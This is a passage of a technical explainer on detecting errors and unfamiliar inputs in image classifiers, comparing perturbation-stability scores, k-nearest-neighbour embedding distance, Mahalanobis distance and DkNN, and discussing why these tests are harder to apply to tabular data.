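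For each unknown dataset, Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from that same dataset, which a deployed system would not have. They report that the choice of tuning images made little difference. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses $\varepsilon$ without any unknown images.

### Finding errors on ordinary images

A perturbation test is worth its extra runs only if it finds errors that softmax confidence misses. Kalita and Singh tested this in 201 evaluations on four datasets: CIFAR-10, the somewhat larger photographs of STL-10, a collection of scenes, and the retinal scans of OCTMNIST. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct labels from incorrect ones. For the "frozen" networks, they trained only the last layer on the new data.

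| Networks | Evaluations | Softmax confidence | Consistency score | Share of labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks (4 types) | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers (3 types) | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 (14) | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed collection of frozen networks (13) | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
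| Groups of five last layers on one frozen network | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score did worse than softmax confidence in every family. For the frozen convolutional networks, the average difference was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and the consistency score did worse for all 16 combinations of network and dataset. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

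Changing the formula did not close the gap. Comparing the full sets of class probabilities, so that a switch of class always counts, raised the AUROC for the frozen convolutional networks from 0.819 to 0.828, and the best variant reached 0.833. Changing the balance between labels and confidence made almost no difference.

Stability also added little when combined with other measures. A statistical model that already used softmax confidence and the logit margin improved by only 0.001 when the share of labels kept was added. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, that share detected errors with an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than guessing, while the margin reached 0.77. Each evaluation had only about 15 such errors, so these two AUROCs are less certain than the overall comparison.

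Averaging the predictions for mirrored and slightly shifted copies, then taking the confidence of the average, did beat the softmax confidence from a single run on the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.939 against 0.920. The two were equal on the mixed collection. Averaging can improve the classifier's estimate of the class probabilities, whereas a stability score only measures how much the estimates disagree.

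### Why stability adds so little

By the flip inequality, a perturbation can change the label only if it moves the logits far enough relative to the margin. A single run on the original input already gives the margin, so perturbing the input adds only information about how the logits move. This information helps to find errors only if the logits tend to move differently for correct and incorrect answers that have the same original logits.

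Kalita and Singh state this as a redundancy condition. Let $Z$ be 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise, let $z$ be the original logits, and let $\Delta$ be the movements caused by all the changes. If $\Delta$ is independent of $Z$ once $z$ is known, $S$ and $D$ do not alter the chance that the label is correct:

$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid S, D, z) = \Pr(Z = 1 \mid z)$$

The best possible score based on $z$ alone therefore has an AUROC at least as high as that of any score that also uses $S$ and $D$. For example, suppose two photographs both have logits of 5, 2 and 1, but only one is labelled correctly. If blurring tends to change the logits of correctly and incorrectly labelled photographs in the same way, the blurred copies cannot help us tell which label is correct.

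To test the condition, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each evaluation into ten groups by margin. Within each group, they measured how well the distance the logits moved separated correct labels from incorrect ones. The AUROC averaged 0.515 over 84 evaluations of frozen networks and was above 0.5 in only 37 of them. Among images with similar margins, mild changes thus moved the logits about equally far whether the label was right or wrong.

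This test is approximate because it holds the margin constant rather than all the logits, and it ignores the direction of the movement. The share of labels kept does depend on direction, and its AUROC within the same groups was 0.535. Stability may therefore add a little information about errors on ordinary images, but too little to justify seven runs.

### Noisy images

The redundancy condition can fail when the original logits are distorted. Kalita and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. On noisy images, the networks' average confidence was 38 percentage points above their accuracy.

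On the four kinds of noise, the consistency score detected errors better than the margin, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher. A score based on blur alone did better still, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.75 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that depended on the noise is likely to change. Feature squeezing uses the same effect to detect attacks.

On blurred images, however, the consistency score was about 0.04 lower than the margin. Over all 19 corruptions it scored 0.828, slightly below softmax confidence at 0.835. A system that switched to stability for every input would therefore do better on noisy images and worse on blurred ones.

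Kalita and Singh also trained a statistical model to combine stability with confidence. On noisy images, adding stability raised the AUROC by 0.13 when they trained the model on labelled examples of the same corruption, by 0.07 when they trained it on other corruptions, including other kinds of noise, and by 0.009 when they trained it only on clean images. Stability is thus most useful when a designer knows what kind of noise to expect and has labelled examples of it.

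### Attacks and unknown inputs

Before they tested attacks and unknown inputs, Kalita and Singh fixed five predictions:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Stability scores will detect attacks, and errors under attack, better than softmax confidence and the margin | Confirmed |
| They will not beat energy or Mahalanobis distance on far-OOD images | Confirmed for the full consistency score, but not for a version using noise alone |
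| They will not beat softmax confidence on near-OOD images | Confirmed |
| No score based on altered copies will beat softmax confidence at finding errors on clean images | Failed: the averaged predictions did |
| The consistency score will rate two deliberately faulty kinds of network as nearly normal, but a changed formula will expose them | Partly confirmed |

Stability scores can also miss a faulty network. One of the two faulty networks had half or more of its inner units switched off at random during use, which made its labels visibly unstable. The other was undertrained. It labelled 79% of images correctly, but its average confidence was only 25%. Because that low confidence barely changed under perturbation, its consistency score was 0.945, almost the same as the 0.955 of a fully trained network. No version of the score detected the fault, although comparing the network's confidence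 with its accuracy would have.

The attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the classifier's error while keeping the change to each colour value within a fixed budget. A budget of 2/255 allows each value to change by up to two steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker in this experiment did not know about the stability test. The unknown inputs were photographs of house numbers (SVHN, far-OOD) and images from CIFAR-100 (near-OOD). The table gives the AUROC for separating clean CIFAR-10 images from each kind of input, averaged over the 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10. Energy is a score that combines all the logits.

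| Score | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 8/255 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Energy | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Consistency score, six changes | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Consistency score, noise only | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.910 | 0.846 |
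| Share of labels kept | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.684 | 0.725 |
| Movement of the embedding | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.768 | 0.811 |

At the smallest budget, the consistency score detected attacks with an AUROC of 0.83, while softmax confidence scored 0.37, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The attack made the networks more confident in their wrong answers than they usually were in their right ones. The consistency score beat softmax confidence in all 42 evaluations at every budget.

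That comparison is less impressive at the larger budgets. An AUROC of 0.02 means the attacked image had the higher confidence in 98% of pairs, so a rule that rejected unusually confident answers would have scored 0.98 on this attack. Such a rule would be useless, because it would discard the classifier's most confident correct answers and an attacker could easily avoid extreme confidence. Still, its score shows that a strong attack of this kind is not hard to detect. The movement of the embedding is a stronger baseline, and it beat the consistency score at every budget.

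The consistency score became less effective as the attack budget grew, falling from 0.83 to 0.73. A larger budget probably lets the attack push an image so far past the decision boundary that mild changes no longer move it back across. An attacker who knows about the test can also aim for stability directly.

On unknown images, the full consistency score trailed softmax confidence on both datasets. The score based on noise alone did better, reaching 0.910 on SVHN and beating softmax confidence in 39 of 42 evaluations. Kalita and Singh had not predicted this, and the advantage disappeared on CIFAR-100, so it needs confirmation on other far-OOD images. The same score was almost useless against the attacks. The movement of the embedding was the best of these scores against attacks at the two smaller budgets, but one of the weaker ones on unknown images. The choice of changes and score therefore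 depends on which kind of input the test is meant to catch.

### A guarantee from a single run

The flip inequality also provides a way to certify that an image would keep its label under the six changes, without applying them to that image. The work happens beforehand, on a calibration set of $n$ images that need no labels. For each image, Kalita and Singh apply the changes and record

$$R = \sqrt{2} \times \text{the largest distance that any change moves the logits}$$

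An image whose margin exceeds its own $R$ keeps its label under all six changes. Finding $R$ for a new image would require running all the copies, so the rule uses a high value from the calibration set. To limit the risk to $\beta$, the threshold $q$ is the calibration value at position $(n+1)(1-\beta)$, rounded up, in ascending order. With 1,000 calibration images and a risk of 5%, $q$ is the 951st smallest value. The rule certifies a new image if its margin exceeds $q$, which takes a single run to check.

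If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration set, the chance that its $R$ exceeds $q$ is at most $\beta$. A certified image's label can change only if its $R$ exceeds $q$, so the chance that the image is certified and its label changes is also at most $\beta$.

This bound held in all 84 evaluations of frozen networks. At a risk of 5%, the rule certified 23% of images on average. It certified 64% of STL-10 images for the transformers but only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for the convolutional networks.

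The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because the 5% is a share of all images, not just the certified ones. Only 1.2% of images were certified, so the bound would hold even if all of them changed labels. In the measured results, only about one certified image in a thousand did so on average.

Certified images were also labelled correctly 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest. The higher accuracy comes from accepting only large margins, and the certificate does not guarantee a correct label. It covers only the six mild changes used in calibration, not worst-case perturbations. When Kalita and Singh applied thresholds calibrated on clean images to corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the rule certified fewer than 1% of them, and none of their labels changed.

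## How distance to the k nearest training points is used to reject inputs

A stability test accepts an unknown input that lies far from every decision boundary. A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) test can reject such an input because it compares the input directly with the training data.

Researchers had used k-NN distance to find anomalies in data with a single class before *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applied it to networks that sort images into many classes. Later comparisons mostly test the 2022 version.

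### The algorithm

The designer prepares the test once for each classifier:

1. Run every training input through the network and record its embedding from the penultimate layer, the one just before the logits.
2. Divide each embedding by its own length, so that its new length is 1, and store the result.
3. Measure the distance from each of a set of held-out known inputs to its k-th nearest stored embedding, and set the threshold so that 95% of them pass.

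For a new input, the test computes the embedding, scales it to length 1 and finds its distance to the k-th nearest stored embedding. It rejects the input if that distance exceeds the threshold. These steps require no examples of unknown inputs and no retraining.

Scaling keeps the direction of an embedding and discards its length. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), and so does (6, 8). Because every scaled embedding lies on a sphere of radius 1, the distance between two of them depends only on the angle $\theta$ between their directions:

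$$r = 2\sin(\theta/2)$$

It ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, so the sphere is a circle, and the four training inputs lie at 0, 5, 10 and 20 degrees. The table gives their distances from two test inputs, one at 12 degrees and one at 90.

| Training direction | Distance from the input at 12° | Distance from the input at 90° |
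|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.21 | 1.41 |
| 5° | 0.12 | 1.35 |
| 10° | 0.03 | 1.29 |
| 20° | 0.14 | 1.15 |

With $k = 2$, the score is the second-smallest distance in each column, which is 0.12 for the input at 12 degrees and 1.29 for the one at 90. With a threshold of 0.30, the test would accept the input at 12 degrees and reject the one at 90.

### Distance as an estimate of density

Training points lie close together where known inputs are common and far apart where they are rare. The distance from an input to its $k$-th nearest training point therefore indicates how common known inputs are around it.

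In the example, two of the four training points lie within 7 degrees of the input at 12 degrees. Half the training data therefore falls in an arc of 14 degrees, which is 3.6% of the data per degree. Around the input at 90 degrees, the arc has to extend 80 degrees each way to include two points, which gives 0.3% per degree. By this estimate, known inputs are about 11 times as common around 12 degrees as around 90.

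The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. If there are $n$ stored embeddings of $m$ numbers each, the estimated density of known inputs at a point $z$ is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{in}}(z) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(z)^{m-1}}$$

where $r_k(z)$ is the distance to the k-th nearest embedding and $c$ is a constant. The numerator and $n$ give the share of training points in the surrounding patch of the sphere, and $c\,r_k^{m-1}$ gives the size of the patch. A larger distance always means a lower estimated density, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other.

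The density values themselves mean little when $m$ is large. The CIFAR-10 network in Sun and colleagues' experiments had embeddings of 512 numbers, so adding 1% to the distance divides the estimated density by about 160. The estimate approaches the true density as the training set grows, but the expected error shrinks only at the rate

$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/(m-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}}$$

With 50,000 training images and $k = 50$, the first term is 0.99. Halving it would take more than $10^{155}$ images. Real embeddings probably vary in far fewer than 512 independent directions, which would make the estimate better than this rate suggests. The test also needs only a roughly correct ranking of inputs, not accurate densities. Even so, experiments support the test more strongly than this convergence result does.

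### The link to the best possible decision

If we knew how densely both known and unknown inputs lie at every point, we could calculate the probability that an input is known. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of unknown inputs among all the inputs the system receives, and let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the densities of known and unknown inputs. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{known} \mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(z)}$$

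The optimal rule accepts an input if this probability is at least some value $\beta$, which depends on how serious the two kinds of mistake are. If they are equally serious, $\beta$ is 0.5.

The difficulty is that nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$ in advance. Sun and colleagues assume that unknown inputs lie evenly over the whole region where known inputs are rare, with a constant density $c_0$, and never occur where known inputs are dense. They then prove that the k-NN rule makes exactly the same decisions as the optimal rule computed from the estimated densities, provided the distance threshold is

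$$\left(\frac{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)\,k}{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c\,n\,c_0}\right)^{1/(m-1)}$$

Suppose one input in ten is unknown, $\beta$ is 0.5 and $c_0$ is 1. The threshold then corresponds to a density of 0.11. An input where the density is 0.05 has a 31% chance of being known, so both rules reject it. Where the density is at least 0.11, there are no unknown inputs under the assumption, so both rules accept.

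The proof depends heavily on the assumption that $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant. The optimal decision depends on the ratio of $p_{\text{in}}$ to $p_{\text{out}}$, but a k-NN test estimates only $p_{\text{in}}$. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant, ranking inputs by $p_{\text{in}}$ gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio. If unknown inputs cluster near 12 degrees in the example, the optimal rule may reject an input there, while the k-NN rule accepts it because its distance is only 0.12. Sun and colleagues also place the edge of the dense region exactly where the theorem requires it. Since nobody knows $\varepsilon$ or $c_0$ in practice, designers instead set the threshold to accept 95% of known inputs.

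### Why embeddings work better than pixels

Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two images show similar things, which is a drawback of measuring distances between the images themselves. For example, shifting a row of alternating white and black pixels, (1, 0, 1, 0), by one pixel gives (0, 1, 0, 1). The shifted row is at a distance of 2 from the original, while a plain grey row, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), is at a distance of only 1.

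A trained network's later layers respond more to shapes and objects than to exact pixel positions, so two photographs of cats can have similar embeddings even if few of their pixels match. Contrastive training, described below, adds an extra layer after the penultimate one, and either layer can supply the embeddings. On ImageNet, the penultimate layer's 2,048 numbers worked better than the extra layer's 128 on every set of unknown images, probably because the larger layer keeps more information.

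### Why the test scales embeddings to length 1

In the ImageNet experiment with contrastive training, scaling lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points, to 38.5%. Without scaling, the test accepted nearly every unknown image.

Scaling the embeddings to length 1 helps because known images had longer embeddings than unknown ones. Suppose the stored embeddings have length 10. A known image, also of length 10, is 70 degrees from its k-th nearest neighbour, at a distance of 11.5. An unknown image of length 2 is at right angles to the training data but only 10.2 away, so it seems closer than the known image. After scaling, the known image is at a distance of 1.15 and the unknown one is correctly farther away, at 1.41.

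The 61 points come from a single network, and the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that known images do not always have longer embeddings than unknown ones.

Sun and colleagues further reduced FPR95 on the same ImageNet network, from 38.5% to 26.5%, by using ReAct to cap unusually large activations before measuring distances.

### How the training method affects the test

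Ordinary classifier training uses a cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for giving the right class a high probability but does not directly reward compact groups of embeddings. Supervised contrastive training directly encourages such groups by pulling embeddings of images from the same class together and pushing those from different classes apart. Known images then lie close to their neighbours, which leaves more of the sphere empty for unknown images to fall into.

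On CIFAR-10, changing from ordinary to contrastive training reduced the average FPR95 of the k-NN test from 29.15% to 11.07%. FPR95 fell on all five sets of unknown images, including a drop from 28% to 2.4% on house numbers. On ImageNet, the average fell from 54.68% to 38.47%, but FPR95 on Textures worsened from 10.9% to 15.6%.

The contrastive loss may not account for all of the improvement, because on CIFAR-10 the contrastive network was trained for 500 epochs and the ordinary one for only 100. Contrastive training also requires planning for rejection before the classifier is trained, whereas anyone can add a k-NN test to a finished network.

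### Choosing k and the number of stored points

If $k$ is 1, a single odd training image can make an unknown input look familiar. If $k$ is larger than the number of training images in a class, the $k$-th neighbour must come from another class, so the distance partly reflects the gap between classes. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has roughly 1,000 training images per class. Averaging the distances to the $k$ nearest points worked about as well as using the $k$-th distance alone.

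Storing every embedding can take a lot of memory. ImageNet has more than a million training images, and their embeddings take up at least 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the embeddings worked almost as well as the full set. FPR95 rose from 38.47% to 39.18% with contrastive training and fell from 54.68% to 54.32% with ordinary training.

The best $k$ was 10 for the 1% sample, compared with 1,000 for the full training set. This fits the density formula, which depends on $k$ and $n$ only through the ratio $k/n$. Dividing both by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so the test still covers a region of about the same size.

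The search adds little time. With the full set of embeddings, classifying an ImageNet image and running the test took 10.5 milliseconds, compared with 7.0 for softmax confidence. With the 1% sample, the difference was too small to measure.

### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance, the main alternative, summarises each class instead of storing its members. It measures how far an embedding $\phi(x)$ is from the average embedding $\mu_c$ of each class $c$:

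$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely embeddings spread around their class averages in each direction. The test rejects the input if the smallest $d_c$ over all the classes is too large.

Dividing by the covariance gives less weight to deviations in directions where known inputs vary a lot. Suppose embeddings have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 1 in the other. An input 3 units from the average in the first direction has $d_c = 9/9 = 1$, while an input 3 units away in the second has $d_c = 9/1 = 9$.

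Mahalanobis distance works well if the embeddings of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and all the clouds have the same spread. Real classes may not have this shape. For example, people write the numeral 7 with or without a bar through it, and a network might place the two forms in separate groups. The class average would then fall in the gap between them. By Mahalanobis distance, an input in this gap would count as the most typical 7, even if no real 7 ever falls there. Its k-NN distance would be large because few training points are nearby. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on their embeddings that rejected the bell shape for every class.

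### The results of 2022

The table gives the FPR95 in Sun and colleagues' main experiments, averaged over five sets of unknown images for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The Mahalanobis test for the contrastive networks is a version called SSD+.

| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax confidence | 57.7% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary | ODIN | 38.4% | 56.5% |
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% | 87.4% |
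| Ordinary | k-NN distance | 29.2% | 54.7% |
| Contrastive | Mahalanobis distance | 16.5% | 63.2% |
| Contrastive | k-NN distance | 11.1% | 38.5% |

k-NN distance had the best average in every group, but it did not win on every set of unknown images. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance accepted only 9% of house numbers, while k-NN accepted 28%.

The ImageNet result with ordinary training is weaker than its average suggests, because nearly all of k-NN's advantage over softmax confidence came from Textures, a set of surface patterns. k-NN accepted 11% of the unknown images in that set, while softmax confidence accepted 68%. k-NN did no better than softmax confidence on the other three sets (plants and animals, and two collections of scenes), accepting 69% on average compared with 67%. On each of these three sets, k-NN with contrastive training accepted fewer unknown images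 than any test did on the network with ordinary training.

Unknown images that resembled the training data were still hard to reject. For the contrastive CIFAR-10 network, k-nearest-neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 38.8% on CIFAR-100, more than three times the average in the table. Mahalanobis distance did worse, at 45.5%.

A test can avoid the bell-shape assumption and still work poorly. Sun and colleagues gave the same contrastive embeddings to several older outlier-detection methods that avoid it. Isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits of the data separate a point from the rest, had an FPR95 of 65%. Local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, had an FPR95 of 40%.

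### Mahalanobis distance after scaling

Mahalanobis distance has since outperformed k-NN on ImageNet. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks of many types on the five sets of unknown images in OpenOOD, a shared benchmark for rejection tests. The average FPR95 was 48.9% for k-NN and 42.5% for Mahalanobis distance, and k-NN did better on only nine of the 44. When Müller and Hein scaled the embeddings to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance, its average FPR95 fell to 34.9%, and Mahalanobis distance did better than k-NN on every network.

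Scaling helps because the lengths of real embeddings vary much more than the bell-shaped model predicts. In networks where Mahalanobis distance worked badly, short embeddings got small distances whether the image was known or not. For example, an image of a single colour activates the network only weakly and so has a short embedding, which the original test may accept. Müller and Hein ran 17 simple checks with artificial images of this kind on each of three networks. Mahalanobis distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of them without scaling, and none with it.

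The choice of network also helps to explain why k-NN did so much better in 2022. On a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, the type Sun and colleagues used for their best ImageNet result, unscaled Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 95.5%, by far its worst result on any of the 44 networks, while k-NN had 47.0%. On a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, Mahalanobis distance did better, with 49.5% against 67.8% for k-NN. But scaling cannot be the whole explanation, because SSD+ already scales its embeddings and still did worse than k-NN in 2022.

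### Where k-NN distance stands now

k-NN distance is still a strong test on small images. OpenOOD tests CIFAR-10 networks on TinyImageNet (near-OOD) and on handwritten digits, textures and scenes (far-OOD), as well as on CIFAR-100 and house numbers, according to *Towards Open World Detection* (2025). *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that k-NN has an AUROC of 0.91 on near-OOD and 0.93 on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10. The AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.82 for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. *COMBOOD* (2026) describes k-NN as the best performer in OpenOOD's evaluation among tests that need no retraining, although COMBOOD's own method beat k-NN in most cases.

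Several newer scores do clearly better on larger images. The table shows average FPR95 for softmax confidence, k-NN and the best score in each of three comparisons.

| Comparison | Softmax confidence | k-NN distance | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 CIFAR-100 networks (Müller and Hein) | 62.1% | 50.9% | 44.1% (scaled Mahalanobis) |
| 44 ImageNet networks (Müller and Hein) | 52.7% | 48.9% | 34.9% (scaled Mahalanobis) |
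| ImageNet, Swin-T transformer (Vendi Novelty Scores) | 57.9% | 51.6% | 39.2% (Vendi novelty score) |

The Swin-T figures come from *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and show the same weakness as the 2022 results. k-NN had the lowest FPR95 of all the scores on Textures, at 39.7%. On SSB-hard, whose unseen classes closely resemble the known ones, k-NN accepted 87.4% of the unknown images, while softmax confidence accepted 80.9%.

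For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, tests based on the logits now perform much better than k-NN. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, report an average FPR95 of 21.9% on ImageNet for SCALE, which rescales the network's activations before computing a score from the logits. Their own method, combined with ReAct, achieved 17.0%. Sun and colleagues reported 54.7% for k-NN on the same type of network.

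SCALE does not have this advantage on every network, though. On the Swin-T transformer, its FPR95 was 85.4%, far worse than k-NN's 51.6%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compared 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50. SCALE had the best average rank, but its results varied widely with the training method, probably because its designers developed it on networks with standard training. The paper recommends distance-based tests such as k-NN for networks with more elaborate training, because these tests usually perform more consistently.

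Though steadier, k-NN distance still depends on the network. In Müller and Hein's comparison, its FPR95 ranged from 26% on a large pretrained transformer to 78% on another kind of network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) conclude in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that the embeddings a network has learned matter more than the formula of the score. They tested NNGuide, which combines similarity to neighbours with the classifier's confidence. It was among the best scores for convolutional networks when the unknown images were far from the training data, but other scores did better on transformers.

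A k-NN test is also worse than softmax confidence at catching the classifier's own mistakes. Across the 56 networks in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, k-NN separated right from wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.85 for softmax confidence. But k-NN was better at separating unknown images from known ones that the classifier had mislabelled, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.68, because softmax confidence tends to be low for both. When the known images were correctly labelled, the AUROC was 0.89 for k-NN and 0.91 for softmax confidence.

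### Checking the labels of neighbours

Neighbours can also show whether the training data supports the classifier's answer. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed DkNN, which checks the labels, not the distances, of an input's neighbours at every layer of the network. If an attacker alters a photograph of a panda so that the network labels it "school bus", its neighbours in the early layers may still be pandas even though those in the last layer are buses, and this disagreement is a sign that something is wrong.

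For each layer $\lambda$, DkNN finds the $k$ training points with the most similar embeddings and collects their labels in a list $\Omega_\lambda$. It then counts, over all the layers, how many of these labels differ from a candidate label $j$:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \left|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \ne j \,\}\right|$$

A raw count is hard to interpret, so DkNN compares it with the counts for a calibration set of known inputs and their true labels. The share of calibration inputs with a count at least as high is the support for label $j$. DkNN chooses the label with the most support, and that label's support is the credibility of the answer.

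Suppose a network has four layers and $k$ is 75, so each input has 300 neighbours in total. If the input is a handwritten 3, perhaps 20 of its neighbours have a label other than "3". If 600 of 750 calibration inputs have at least 20 disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 80%. If the input is a printed letter, even the most common label among its neighbours might have 150 that disagree with it. If only 45 calibration inputs have that many, the credibility is 6%. Rejecting answers with a credibility below 5% would discard at most about 5% of known inputs, as long as they come from the same source as the calibration set.

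Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on all three. The table shows its average credibility on unknown and rotated images, next to the original network's softmax confidence.

| Network trained on | Test images | Softmax confidence | DkNN credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 33% | 6% |
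| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

Credibility was lower in every case, but these averages do not show how well a threshold would separate known from unknown inputs. Softmax confidence was above 80% for most known images, while credibility varied more, especially for house numbers. A low average credibility is therefore weaker evidence of good separation than a low average softmax confidence would be.

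DkNN also recovered the right label for many adversarial examples. On digits altered by a Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy rose from 0.7% to 94.4%, because many neighbours still belonged to the original class. It rose to only 16.8% for an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, although most of the wrong answers had low credibility. The attackers in these trials did not take DkNN into account.

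Neighbours can also help the person who reviews a rejected input. Papernot and McDaniel looked at a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an ImageNet network had labelled "basketball". The nearest training images with that label showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket" and the nearest images showed tennis players on grass, which suggests that the ball had influenced the original label. They also found images in the digit and house-number test sets for which DkNN confidently disagreed with the official label, and many of those official labels were wrong.

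Testing whether the neighbours' labels agree and testing how far away the neighbours are can lead to opposite decisions. In the earlier example, suppose all four training directions belong to the class "cat". The nearest neighbours of the input at 90 degrees are all cats, so their labels agree, although the k-th distance is 1.29. Now suppose the only training points are a cat at 10 degrees and a dog at 14. An input at 12 degrees is 0.03 from each, so a distance test accepts it, but its neighbours' labels disagree. Distance therefore detects novel inputs, while disagreement mainly detects ambiguous ones. Dubuisson and Masson proposed similar separate rules in 1993. DkNN can still catch some novel inputs because it checks every layer, and an input whose neighbours agree in the last layer may have neighbours from many classes in earlier layers.

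## Why both tests are easier to apply to images than to tables

Both tests depend on a judgement about which inputs count as close. A perturbation test relies on the altered copies being close enough to the original to deserve the same label, and a k-NN test relies on a short distance meaning a similar input. For photographs, a designer can usually decide what counts as close without knowing much about the task. In a table of records such as patients, loan applications or network connections, what counts as close can differ from one column to the next.

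### What makes closeness easier to define for images

Every number in an image measures the brightness of one colour at one point, usually on a scale from 0 to 255, so a change of two steps means much the same in any pixel. A designer can therefore limit a perturbation of the whole image with a single number.

Ordinary variation between photographs shows which changes to an image are harmless. Two photographs taken a second apart from the same tripod differ slightly in most of their pixels because the sensor adds random noise. Changes in light, focus and file compression also alter a photograph without altering what it shows. A perturbation test that adds faint noise to a copy or brightens it imitates variation that will occur in the classifier's inputs anyway.

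People can also check an altered image by eye. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, applied the same attack to a photograph of a sleeping koala and to a medical record used for predicting diabetes. The altered photograph looked the same as before, but the changes to the record were easy to see. Noticing a change in a table doesn't tell a reader whether it matters, though. It takes a clinician to judge whether a glucose reading that goes from 118 to 131 should change the diagnosis.

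Embeddings give images a further advantage in a k-NN test. Pixel distance measures similarity poorly, but networks trained on large collections of photographs place similar pictures close together, and a designer can reuse such a network on new photographs. Reuse is harder with tables, because a hospital's columns have little in common with a bank's. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *Tabular Bench* that ensembles of decision trees often outperform neural networks on tables. A tree ensemble has no inner layer like the one that supplies an image embedding, so the simplest k-NN test for it computes distance directly from the column values.

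### Units can decide which row is nearest

Suppose a bank wants to know which of two past customers is more like a new one, who is 40 years old and earns 50,000 a year. The first is 41 and earns 52,000, and the second is 70 and earns 50,100. The table gives their straight-line distances from the new customer, first with income in single units and then with income in thousands.

| Past customer | Income in units | Income in thousands |
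|---|---|---|
| 41 years old, earns 52,000 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| 70 years old, earns 50,100 | 104 | 30 |

The 70-year-old is far closer when income is measured in units, because a gap of 100 in income outweighs a gap of 30 in age, but the 41-year-old is closer when the same incomes are measured in thousands.

The usual remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 15 years for age and 20,000 for income, the 41-year-old is 0.12 away and the 70-year-old is 2.0 away, whichever unit the bank uses for income. But this scaling gives every column equal weight, whether or not it matters to the decision. It also depends on which other customers are in the table. A few extremely rich customers could raise the standard deviation of income to 200,000. An income gap of 50,000 would then count as 0.25, slightly less than a four-year age gap (0.27).

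Mahalanobis distance also removes the effect of units and accounts for correlations between columns, but it doesn't reflect which columns matter to the decision.

Perturbations raise the same difficulty. Adding 1 to a patient's systolic blood pressure is trivial, but adding 1 to a body temperature in degrees Celsius could turn a healthy reading into a fever. He and colleagues therefore propose dividing the change in each column by that column's standard deviation, so that a change of the same size counts for more in a column with a narrow range.

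### Categories have no slightly different value

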